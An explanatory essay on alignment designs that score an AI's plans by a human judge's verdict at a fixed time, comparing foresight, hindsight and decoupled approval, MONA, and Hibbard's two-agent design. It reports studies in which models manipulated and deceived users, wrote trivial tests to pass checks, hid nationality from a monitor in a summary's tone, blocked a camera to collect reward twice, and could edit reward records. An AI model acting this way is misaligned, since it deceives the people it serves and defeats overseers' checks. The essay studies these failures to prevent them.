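# Human judgement at a fixed time as the measure of what an AI achieves

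## What it means to make a person's judgement the goal of an AI

An AI system that plans ahead needs a standard for telling better results from worse ones. AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has produced many proposals for this standard, and one family of them uses a person's judgement. The designers give the AI the goal of bringing about a future that this person would judge to be good, or at least OK, instead of describing a good future to it. A person's judgement changes over the years, and an AI can help to change it, so the designers have to say which version of the person they mean. They could choose the person as she is today, before the AI has done anything, the person who will live with the results, or a wiser version of her who may never exist. An AI that aims at the approval of one version can have reason to do things that another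 version would hate.

### The trouble with writing values down

Stating the values outright, the obvious alternative, quickly goes wrong. Hibbard (2015) shows this in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* with an imagined corporation, Omniscience, whose central AI has a better model of human society than any human could follow. The chief executive gives up trying to understand the model and tells the AI to maximise profits. A human employee would balance that order against unspoken norms such as not stealing and not killing, but the AI would keep to those norms only to the extent that breaking them cost money. The executive therefore adds an order not to harm anyone. Someone must then decide whether harm includes driving a hard bargain or selling people things they don't need, while too much generosity would bankrupt the company and harm the shareholders. To decide, the executive would have to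 understand the AI's model, having already given up on doing so.

Stating the goal as a number instead of in words doesn't solve the problem. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) observes that once a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people care about) becomes the core objective, people and AI agents alike tend to maximise the proxy and lose the value behind it. Its example is academic hiring, where Darwin and Turing would never have got a post by today's criteria. It is easy to find an explicit measure, but hard to find one that applies and stays dependable in any condition that might come up, including the unforeseen conditions that a powerful AI would be likely to bring about.

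People can often see that a situation they never foresaw is bad without being able to state the rule it breaks, which is the attraction of defining an AI's goal by a person's judgement. The broader strategy is usually called indirect normativity. Pablo's *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts it with direct specification. In indirect normativity, designers fix the AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. *Indirect decision theory*, an Arbital page from the researcher Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, explains the motive. The writer's preferences probably correspond to some scoring of possible worlds, but that scoring is unlikely to have a simple specification, and he certainly doesn't know it. He therefore defines the value of a world as how good he would judge it "after an idealized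 process of reflection". The judge could also be an ordinary person on an ordinary day, rather than an idealised self.

### Scores, plans and searches

In decision theory, an outcome is a way the world could turn out. An objective is the standard by which a system ranks outcomes, and a utility function is an objective that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Using numbers is less restrictive than it may seem, because von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a utility function can represent any preferences over gambles that meet four conditions. Two of them, as Hibbard sets them out, are that the chooser can compare any two options and that the comparisons never run in a circle. The other two are technical conditions on preferences between probabilistic mixtures of options.

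Plans rarely have certain results, so the system chooses between them by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Hibbard gives the example of a robot police officer that sees a hitman aiming at a victim. The utility is 1.0 if nobody is shot, 0.8 if the hitman dies and the victim is unharmed, and 0.0 if both die. With Hibbard's made-up probabilities, shooting has an expected utility of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots.

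An optimiser is a system that generates possible plans, predicts where each one leads, and picks the one whose predicted outcome scores highest on its objective. Calling a system an optimiser doesn't imply that it has feelings or wishes. The designers' intentions affect this search only through the scores.

The judge's verdict serves as the score for each plan the AI considers. Nobody could ask a real person about millions of plans, so in practice the AI predicts the verdict. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this arrangement for an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The designers train one model to predict what the cameras will show and another to predict how humans would rate that footage, then search for actions that lead to highly rated footage. If the AI is unsure of the verdict, it can still compare plans by expected utility, weighting each possible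 score by its probability. For example, the judge might score a bold plan 0.9 if she likes bold changes and 0.1 if she dislikes them. If there is a 60 per cent chance that she likes them, the plan's expected score is 0.58, so the AI would choose a dull plan that she would score 0.7 either way.

### The formula and the choices inside it

The goal now fits on one line:

**U(outcome) = the verdict on that outcome of judge J as J is at reference time t**

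The verdict is either a score from 0 to 1 or a yes-or-no answer. The designers still have to decide who judges, at what reference time, about which judged time, from what evidence, and in answer to what question.

Choosing whose judgement counts is partly a political matter. Hibbard notes that if only one person's values go into a powerful AI, that person becomes a dictator. He therefore has the AI use models of everyone alive to score each outcome between 0 and 1, then average the scores, with parents or guardians answering for small children. The judge can also be an institution. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes a system that adjudicates human rights. A court may be harder to sway than one person, but the paper concedes that the AI would have an incentive to manipulate the people who decide its cases.

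The reference time determines which version of a person does the judging. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food, so it must choose which Alice to obey. In a darker version, designers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it has learned during training that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. The final Alice is truly content, but the initial Alice would be horrified. Even a difference of hours can matter, since hunger and arousal reliably shift people's impatience and attitude to risk, according to evidence reviewed by Kanwal and Tran (2026) in *Constructive Alignment*. The earlier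 judgement is not automatically the right one, though. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes of mind, which an AI should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might do better to ignore.

The judged time is the period the verdict is about, and it can be long before or after the reference time. A person today can judge a prediction about 2040, and a person in 2040 can judge what happened in 2030. Events outside the judged time don't affect the score, so an AI whose judge considers only the day of an inspection has no incentive to make the next day go well. Hibbard's AI adds up scores over many future moments, discounting each by a constant factor per time step, and he suggests keeping that factor close to 1 so that distant consequences still count.

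A judge scores a description of an outcome, footage of it or a set of readings, rather than the outcome itself. This evidence can be false. For example, an AI guarding a diamond could tamper with the camera.

The judge's verdict depends on what question is asked and how. People favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate and turn against it when they hear the matching death rate. Kanwal and Tran also report that people's preferences differ depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. "Is this future good?" and "Is this future OK?" are also different questions, and the second is hard to define. The judge could instead score actions rather than worlds. Arbital recommends this because worlds are enormous, and judging one properly might take so much thought that the judge would become a very different person, while actions are "close to home".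 Judging an action well still requires some understanding of its consequences, but Arbital answers that the judge only has to be as wise as the AI, since consequences that the AI cannot anticipate could not guide its choice.

### Foresight, hindsight and decoupling

Suppose the designers care about the state of the world in 2040 and trust a particular woman to judge it. They could have the AI ask "what will she say in 2040?" or "what would she say today about 2040?" The two sound like variants of one goal, and the judged time is the same in both. Written out, with x for the outcome, they come apart:

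- In 2040: U(x) = the verdict on x of the judge **as x has made her**
- Today: U(x) = the verdict on x of the judge **as she is now**

In the 2040 version, the outcome is what she judges, but it also shapes who she is when she judges it. The AI can raise the score by improving the world or by changing her, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. In the version that uses her present self, changing her later doesn't raise the score, because only her present judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues draw the same distinction for judgements made step by step. Their "real-time reward" objective scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, while their "initial reward" objective scores every moment by her preferences at the start. They find serious faults in both, but the two objectives can lead to opposite actions, and an engineer who specifies a single fixed "human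 preference" has chosen between them without noticing.

A person can judge a predicted outcome before anyone carries out the plan (judgement in foresight), or judge the outcome afterwards, while living in it (judgement in hindsight). One argument for hindsight is that ratings given straight after an interaction may overrepresent surface qualities and miss consequences that appear only later, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings given at the end of each conversation by a larger language model playing the customer. Satisfaction rose steadily during training, while the customers' true utility (which counts a purchase that fails the customer's requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0) fell until it was negative. The chatbot had learned, for instance, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none of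 them did. When the simulated customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, satisfaction and true utility rose together. A separate study with human participants pointed the same way.

This is good evidence against trusting forecasts that the AI itself has influenced, but much weaker evidence for letting a person's later self make the judgement. In Liang and colleagues' mathematics, the customer's preferences are identical in the foresight and hindsight cases, and only the source of her beliefs about the outcome differs. Their method therefore improves the information she judges from, but doesn't address an AI that changes what she cares about. Their "foresight" rating also comes rather late. The customer has not yet used the television, but the sales talk is part of the chatbot's plan and has already influenced her by the time she rates it.

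Decoupling protects the judge from the plan. A judgement is coupled if the outcome has had a chance to shape the judge, and decoupled if the outcome has not affected her. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give a simple coupled case in which a personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and optimises the answers. The assistant may learn to turn her into someone who gives high ratings. In their simplest decoupled arrangement, the AI sends a supervisor a description of an action, the supervisor scores it, and only then does the AI act. Foresight like this is more or less automatically decoupled, since an action cannot influence a score that already exists. A later judge can also be decoupled, provided she lives in a different future from the one she is judging. Christiano and colleagues want that separation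 so that making the inhabitants of a world easy to please cannot improve the world's score.

### An invented example: the town's water

This example and its numbers are made up. A town has unsafe drinking water and puts an AI in charge of the problem. The AI has found three plans. *Repair* makes the water clean. *Fake* leaves the water unsafe and tampers with the measuring instruments. *Persuade* also leaves the water unsafe, but influences the residents so that they no longer mind. The judge is one resident, and the table gives her verdicts under three versions of the goal.

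| Which judge, with what evidence | Repair | Fake | Persuade | The optimiser picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later judge, living in the outcome | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Persuade |
| Earlier judge, shown the instrument readings | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fake |
| Earlier judge, given a true description | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Repair |

The later judge gives Repair only 0.8 because real repairs mean dug-up streets and higher bills, and the new pipes are not perfect. Under Fake, she avoids the roadworks and higher bills and sees flawless readings. Under Persuade, she has no complaints, so it gets full marks. An AI whose goal is her later judgement will therefore leave her satisfied but still drinking bad water.

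If the reference time is moved to before the AI starts, and the resident sees the predicted readings for each plan, this removes the gain from persuasion but not the gain from false evidence. Persuade leaves the instruments accurate, so its predicted readings show unsafe water, and the resident, who has not yet been persuaded, minds very much. Persuade now loses to Repair by 0.7, where it used to win by 0.2. Fake still beats Repair by 0.1, because the doctored readings look as good to the resident at the earlier time as they did at the later one.

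Better evidence alone would not have been enough either. If the later judge learned the truth about the water, Fake would fail, but Persuade would still score 1.0, because she would not mind that the water was unsafe. Repair wins only when both changes are made. Suppose a repair had a one in ten chance of working, and a failed repair left the water unsafe, with a score of 0.1. Its expected score would be 0.17, and the AI would still choose it over the other two plans.

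The last row assumes the judge has a true description. Someone has to produce that description, and if the AI does, it could falsify the description too.

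## Why a judge who can be influenced will be manipulated

In the water example, Persuade beat Repair under the later judge because the invented scores let it. The argument that a capable AI would do the same in real cases has four premises:

1. The judge's verdict depends on the state she is in when she gives it.
2. The AI's actions affect that state.
3. Some changes to the judge raise the verdict more cheaply than improving the world does.
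4. The AI selects plans by their expected verdict, and its search can find those changes.

If all four hold, some plan that changes the judge outscores the honest plans, and the AI selects it. The AI doesn't need malice or any other attitude towards the judge. It predicts the judge's later opinion under each plan, just as it predicts the weather and the price of pipes. Carroll and colleagues describe how this works in recommender systems, which choose what people see on a video site or a social network. To predict clicks over several weeks, such a system has to model, at least implicitly, how the things it shows people change their tastes. If some of those changes lead to more clicks, the plans that cause them score higher, even if nobody programmed the system to prefer gullible users.

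### How far the premises hold

A judge's verdict clearly depends on what she believes, feels and values that day. Even if she has one true set of preferences underneath all this, Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could find it for the AI to aim at. Current methods for learning preferences from behaviour mix up what a person wants with what she believes and how well she acts on her wants and beliefs, so a beginner who plays chess badly looks like someone trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues also cite results showing that learning human biases is impossible in general.

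The AI can influence any judge who gives her verdict after it has started to act. Often it can't avoid doing so. A news feed, for example, has to show her something. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, provide some of the best evidence on how much a machine can change people's minds. They had already found AI more persuasive than laypeople and elite competitive debaters. To see whether long practice would close the gap, they recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI shifted attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). It was also better at getting people to donate to charity.

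This is strong evidence that AI can change what people think and do through text alone. But the AI's task in the experiment was to persuade, so the result isn't evidence that an AI trained on people's verdicts will start manipulating them. It also doesn't separate manipulation from good argument. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms that the researchers had listed in advance as possible causes of giving, including both emotional activation and plain information about what a donation achieves.

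The premise that manipulation is easier than doing the job honestly is the most open to dispute. In its support, Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that gathers resources for people to use later and is judged by how happy those people are with the result. Doing this honestly may mean making money in a competitive economy, and manipulating the future people into being happy might be much easier. Christiano and colleagues offer this as a worry, without measurements to support it. The premise also won't hold for every job, because manipulation is a waste of effort when the job is easy to do properly.

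Unfortunately, people most want powerful AI for hard jobs, where the honest plan is slow, expensive or likely to fail. Manipulation also needs only a slightly higher score than the honest plan, because an optimiser picks whichever plan scores highest. Most real improvements leave the judge something to complain about, as Repair did, and changing the judge can remove the complaint.

An AI could find such changes with or without explicit planning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more frequent. Training therefore strengthens whatever pleases the judge, even if no part of the system represents it as manipulation.

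In 2024 two groups of researchers showed this happening in language models. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up-style feedback from simulated users in settings that imitated practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get good feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. That makes the behaviour hard to catch. An auditor who read 50 conversations, each with a different user picked at random, would have a 36 per cent chance of finding no susceptible users.

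This manipulation arose from training, as the argument predicts. The experiment's weak point is that its users were simulated, so it can't show how many real people would respond the same way.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people assess a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they favour. Some earlier work had shown models gaming rewards that researchers had deliberately made easy to game. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) studied standard RLHF instead. They measured how accurately human evaluators judged a model's answers, against known correct labels, before and after training. They found that the models had learned to convince evaluators of wrong answers. On programming tasks, the trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators designed. These programs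 were also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people usually check for.

Those models exploited the limits of what a person can check, without changing the evaluators' values. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot did much the same to simulated customers. The argument covers these cases too, because misleading someone changes her beliefs, which are part of her state. But protecting the judge's values would not have helped the evaluators, who already wanted correct programs.

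### A formal model of a judge who changes

The standard mathematical model of a planning agent is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, so the model doesn't represent a person who changes her mind.

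Carroll and colleagues make room for her with what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, each written θ, covering anything that affects her evaluations
- A, the AI's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the AI takes action a
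- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person gives that step when she is in state θ

The subscript on R makes the verdict depend on the judge's state, and the rule T lets the AI's action change that state. The model leaves open whose scores the AI should add up. Two of the eight options that Carroll and colleagues compare matter most here. H is the horizon, meaning the number of steps that the planner takes into account:

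- Real-time reward: the sum over all steps of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), where θt is the person's state at step t
- Final reward: the sum over all steps of R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), where θH is her state at the end

A recommender system trained on clicks roughly maximises real-time reward. Under final reward, the person as she is at the end scores every step, including the early ones. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and RLHF, since annotators compare answers after reading them, when an answer may already have flattered or misled the annotator.

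In their main example, an AI can at each step either expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original, natural state. In that state, he rates exposure −100 and being left alone 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates exposure 100 and being left alone −100.

Under real-time reward, natural Bob still judges the first exposure, so it scores −100. Every later exposure scores 100, because by then Bob is a conspiracy theorist. Exposing him at all H steps therefore totals 100H − 200, while leaving him alone totals 10H.

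| Number of steps (H) | Real-time reward, leave Bob alone | Real-time reward, expose him every time | Final reward, leave Bob alone | Final reward, expose him every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |

An AI that maximises real-time reward leaves Bob alone if it plans for only one or two steps. If it plans for three or more, it turns him into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. An AI that maximises final reward does this even with a single step, because the first exposure is scored by the conspiracy theorist Bob has become, who gives it 100, and natural Bob's −100 is never counted. Carroll and colleagues call final reward a "carte blanche" for influence, and of their options it is the closest to asking a later judge about everything that has happened.

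Saying that an AI has influenced someone requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the way the person's cognitive state would have developed if the AI had done nothing throughout. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes that state develop differently from the baseline. They deliberately include influence that is only a side effect, so their definition doesn't refer to what the AI is trying to do.

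The paper's Theorem 1 generalises the arithmetic. Suppose a person has two possible cognitive states, her original one and one that the AI can move her to by a particular action. Suppose also that the AI can reach a situation where that action is available, that chance plays no part, and that the change is irreversible. If the long-run average score per step that her changed self would give the AI is higher, by some fixed margin, than the best her original self would give it without any influence, then for a long enough horizon every policy that is optimal for real-time reward influences her.

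In the proof, influencing the judge loses points once but gains points at every step afterwards, so a gain of 1 point per step makes up for a loss of 1,000 points after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because doing nothing restores his old self, but the same reasoning applies to him. The theorem's condition is also rather easy to meet, because the changed person only has to give higher scores than the original person gave, even if her life is worse by every standard except her own.

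A defender of real-time reward could object that the example works only because of the numbers chosen. If natural Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score exposure far below −100, and lower still for longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues answer that the other Bob could then raise his own scores, and the escalation would never end. Adding the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers dispute.

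A more awkward problem is that good and bad influence can have the same numbers. Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's story with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. Diana gives the nudge −100 when she is tired and 100 once she is energised, and every other number also matches Bob's. Many people would welcome the nudge and be appalled by the conspiracy theories, but a rule based only on the numbers can't allow one and forbid the other. Whoever writes the objective has to judge which changes to a person are legitimate.

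### The paperclip advertisement

Natural Bob at least objects, but Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which nobody would notice anything to object to. A man watches a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer whose only aim is to increase the number of paperclips. Five years later, after thinking it over, he decides that paperclips are great and dedicates his time to making them. He can examine how he reached this conclusion and find nothing wrong. If his considered verdict at that later time defines the AI's goal, a world full of paperclips is a great outcome and the AI should help bring it about. The AI has no incentive to warn him about the advertisement or stop him from seeing it.

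The manipulator in this story is the marketer. An AI that serves a later judge will therefore also serve whoever manipulated that judge beforehand, even if the AI took no part. If a man who loves paperclips is easier to satisfy, an AI with the marketer's skill could choose the advertisement itself.

Christiano and colleagues suggest a solution that doesn't require anyone to understand how the advertisement works. Before he saw it, the man could have watched any number of other advertisements, and he had no strong preference among them. Nearly all the versions of him who saw a different one think the paperclip outcome is pretty bad, which is a reason to distrust the one version who disagrees. The method relies on manipulation being rare, meaning it happens only when someone selects an action very carefully from many alternatives.

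Christiano and colleagues also describe how this approach could fail. If people could think straight only in the kind of air they are used to, and slowly went crazy in most other mixtures, then averaging over many possible atmospheres would make craziness the normal verdict and sanity the suspicious exception. The AI would also need to understand the conditions under which human thinking works. And it would have to work out what people would have concluded in worlds that never existed, including worlds in which the marketer made a different choice. Christiano and colleagues call the approach their best guess and say that formalizing it would raise many complications.

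### Does a shorter horizon help?

Under real-time reward, Bob was safe as long as the AI planned only one or two steps ahead. This suggests a simple remedy of building AI systems that don't plan far enough ahead to gain from manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues accept that a shorter horizon does rule out some kinds of influence, because a system that looks five steps ahead can't learn in training to carry out a scheme that takes ten. Other kinds remain possible but stop being worthwhile, as in Bob's case, because the benefit comes too late to make up for what the system gives up to get it.

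But shortening the horizon can also create an incentive, and clickbait is their example. A recommender system can offer a reader ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations, and her later scores drop. A system that looks only one step ahead doesn't count that drop, so it offers clickbait to every reader who isn't yet disillusioned. A system that looks further ahead counts the drop and offers news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motivations for exploring longer horizons.

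No horizon length is safe in general. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile with two, worthwhile for some longer horizons, and not worthwhile again beyond those. A short horizon doesn't protect even Bob if the objective is final reward.

A very short horizon would also make the AI much less useful. Repairing a water system takes months, and an AI that considers only the immediate effect of each action has no reason to order pipes.

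### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the short horizon without losing the long-term plans. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow from it. MONA gives it credit only for this:

**r_MONA = r_I + r_A**

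Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The AI orders the pipes because the overseer can see that pipes will be needed.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which the AI earns a high reward for something its designers didn't want by combining at least two necessary steps, none of which is enough on its own. Influencing a judge today to get a better verdict tomorrow is one example. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

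The MONA paper acknowledges that its proof leaves one incentive in place. The present reward includes the overseer's approval of the present action, so the AI still benefits from making the overseer believe that the action will turn out well. MONA therefore can't stop a chatbot from telling people what they want to hear, because flattery can win approval in a single reply.

MONA was tested in three artificial settings, two of which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model. In one of those two, the model helped shape the standard by which it would later be judged. It wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that earned reward by passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem, so it earned high reward but did badly on separate, better tests. Under MONA, it earned less reward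 but wrote better programs.

In the other language-model setting, the AI summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on that summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher with $61,468 of income and $61,113 of expenses as having a very low ratio of debt to income. For an English teacher with identical finances, it warned that the margin was extremely low. The monitor hardly ever penalised these summaries. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

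In the third setting, a small grid, an agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. It learned to do this under ordinary training with a long enough horizon, but not under MONA.

All three settings were built to make hacking possible, so they show that training can produce it, but not how often it would. In the programming case, the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The comparison is still fair, because ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead they optimised.

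An AI trained with MONA learns only plans whose value the overseer can foresee, so it can miss excellent plans that look like mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder until the game was over, and MONA would have had difficulty producing it. In January 2025 the researchers presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend using it to train the ones that existed then.

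MONA also stops working if approval depends on actual outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's foresight with a trial run, in which a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision and the result served as approval for the summary. The hidden signals came back because the model could still benefit from influencing the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a warning against the kind of hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues recommend. But the two groups are worried about different failures. Hindsight helps against a sales pitch that misleads in a single step, which Farquhar and colleagues would rather address by making the overseer better at assessing each step.

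Real overseers will have worse foresight than the ones in these experiments. In the grid world, approval was calculated from the intended behaviour. Even when noise was added to the approval, the agent did well without hacking at some horizons. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried small runs with approval from a learned model. These showed no hacking, but the best of them produced the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. The paper also reports results from the original team's released data, in which ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent, against 0.0 and 99.9 per cent for MONA. Those figures confirm the published result but are not a new test of it.

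That isn't very reassuring, because an agent that has barely learned its task has had little chance to learn to cheat. Heath's best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and he attributes the result to too little training. His learned overseer also had an advantage that a real one might lack, since half of it was a classifier trained to recognise hacking. MONA was attractive because it should work even when the overseer can't recognise hacking.

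## Using the judge as they were before the AI acted

Designers can remove an AI's reason to change the judge by having it always serve the judge as she was at a fixed time before it started work. Hibbard worked out a detailed version of this design after a critic found the flaw in his simpler proposal.

### From smiles to an earlier judge

Hibbard (2001) made the simpler proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines*. Machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and the happiness they recognised would reinforce their behaviour.

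Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about powerful AI, objected on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote that a drug that made people euphoric would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" (quoted in Hibbard's 2003 reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). The machine would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins, so tests on a weaker version would not reveal the problem.

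A more accurate smile recogniser would reject the mannequins, because they aren't people. It wouldn't help with the drug, which produces real smiles on real people, so that problem needs a different remedy.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard accepts that his 2001 scheme might lead an AI to alter people so that they express more happiness. He connects this with the AI theorist Marcus Hutter's warning that any advanced AI rewarded by humans may manipulate or threaten them to get more reward. A cartoon in the book shows an AI that earns a reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that the reward keeps coming whether it helps him or not.

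### One agent to learn, another to act

Hibbard's later design divides the work between two agents because only a powerful AI could learn human values accurately, but such an AI is dangerous until it has learned them.

The learning agent only observes. It searches for the model of the world that best explains its observations, allowing for how plausible each model was initially. It must observe actions to learn their consequences, so many surrogate agents act in its place. Each surrogate talks to one person and not to other surrogates, which stops any of them from building a model of society. Hibbard proves that the learning agent will report its model accurately. The standard it optimises depends only on the model and on observations made before the report, so a false report can't improve its score.

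The acting agent then takes its goal from the finished model, which contains simulated versions of everyone the learning agent observed. Questioning these simulated people has an advantage over asking real people to write down their values, because people do that badly. Hibbard mentions experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many of the men then explained why they had preferred it. A simulated person can score a vast number of futures one at a time without having to explain anything.

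In equation 7.7, the AI runs the model forward to a possible future and asks the simulated person living there to rate her own recent experience from 0 to 1. The model involves chance, so her answer can vary. The equation averages the possible answers, weighting each by its probability and leaving out the cases where she doesn't answer in time. For example, suppose she says 0.9 with probability 0.6, 0.4 with probability 0.2, and otherwise doesn't answer. The score is (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.775.

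This is judgement in hindsight, and it has the fault of the 2001 proposal: the AI can raise the score by altering her.

Equation 7.9 still takes an average, but the answers now come from the person as she was before the AI acted. The AI runs two copies of the model, one at the possible future and one at an earlier moment. It turns a short period of the future into an interactive display with pictures and sound, and connects the earlier person to it. She chooses what to look at, and the AI sends back what she would see and hear, until she gives a score. The average uses the probabilities of her answers.

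The resulting utility function has three arguments:

- h_m, the history from which the AI learned its model
- h_x, the history that determines the judges' state (the reference time)
- h′, the history they are judging, which runs on into the future (the judged time)

Equation 7.13 fills the middle place with the first history:

**u(h_m, h′) = u(h_m, h_m, h′)**

The judges of every possible future are the people as they were when the learning agent finished its model. Hibbard also fixes the list of judges at that moment, because otherwise the AI could gain by creating new people who were easy to please.

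Using the judge as they were before the AI acted reverses the result for Bob, whom an AI could turn into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob as he was before the AI acted judges every step of a ten-step plan, exposing him to conspiracy theories throughout scores −1,000 and leaving him alone scores 100.

A drawback is that the judge sees a visualisation of the future instead of living in it. Hibbard admits that this is less accurate than experience, but he expects that people on the whole would give low scores to catastrophes they were shown. A more serious worry is that the acting agent supplies the visualisation software, so the judge relies on the system whose plans she is scoring to show her each future. Hibbard also says that nobody could compute his equations exactly with the resources available in this universe, so they define a goal that a real system could only approximate.

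### What the protection depends on

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of an envelope to explain the advantage of a past standard. Suppose someone switches on an agent and tells it to maximise whatever reward a person wrote in the envelope an hour ago. If the agent properly obeys, it can't do anything to make the goal easier. If the instruction instead refers to the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own.

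Hibbard's judge is like the envelope from an hour ago. Three conditions have to hold for this to protect her:

1. Her state at the reference time lies in the past, beyond the reach of any AI's actions.
2. The objective refers to that state and not to a record of it.
3. The AI's estimate of that state is sound, which includes allowing for how its own actions have affected the evidence.

The need for a sound estimate is the least obvious of these, and the town with unsafe water can illustrate it. Suppose the AI started work in January, and its goal is the resident's judgement as it was then. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she didn't mind the water. In June it can ask her what she thought in January, and people's reports of their past views are right 98 per cent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

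There is an 11.6 per cent chance that she will say she didn't mind, which would raise the AI's estimate from 10 to 84 per cent, and an 88.4 per cent chance that she will say she did, which would lower it to 0.2 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average exactly 10 per cent, a result called conservation of expected evidence. An AI that reasons soundly can expect to learn something by asking, but it can't expect the answer to move its estimate in a direction it chooses.

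### Records that the AI can alter

The AI can't change the resident as she was in January, but it can change a file about her. Any real system would store its information about the judge somewhere, whether as survey answers, transcripts or a finished model like Hibbard's. If the program scores outcomes by whatever the file contains at the time of scoring, the AI can raise its score by editing the file instead of changing the woman.

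Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for reward functions. One solution they examine is current-reward-function optimisation, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on agents that can rewrite their own code. Suppose S_t is the state of the world at step t and Θ_t is the version of the reward function in force then. An agent choosing an action at step k could add up either of these:

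- Ordinary optimisation: the sum over future steps of R(S_t; Θ_t)
- Current-reward-function optimisation: the sum over future steps of R(S_t; Θ_k)

An ordinary agent gains by replacing its reward function with a more generous one, because the replacement will score everything that follows. An agent that scores the future with its current function, even after a replacement, gains nothing from the change. Hibbard gives a human example, although he uses it to make a point about self-delusion. A man holding a syringe of an addictive drug imagines his life as an addict. He turns the drug down because he judges that life by what he cares about now, which is his health, family, friends and work.

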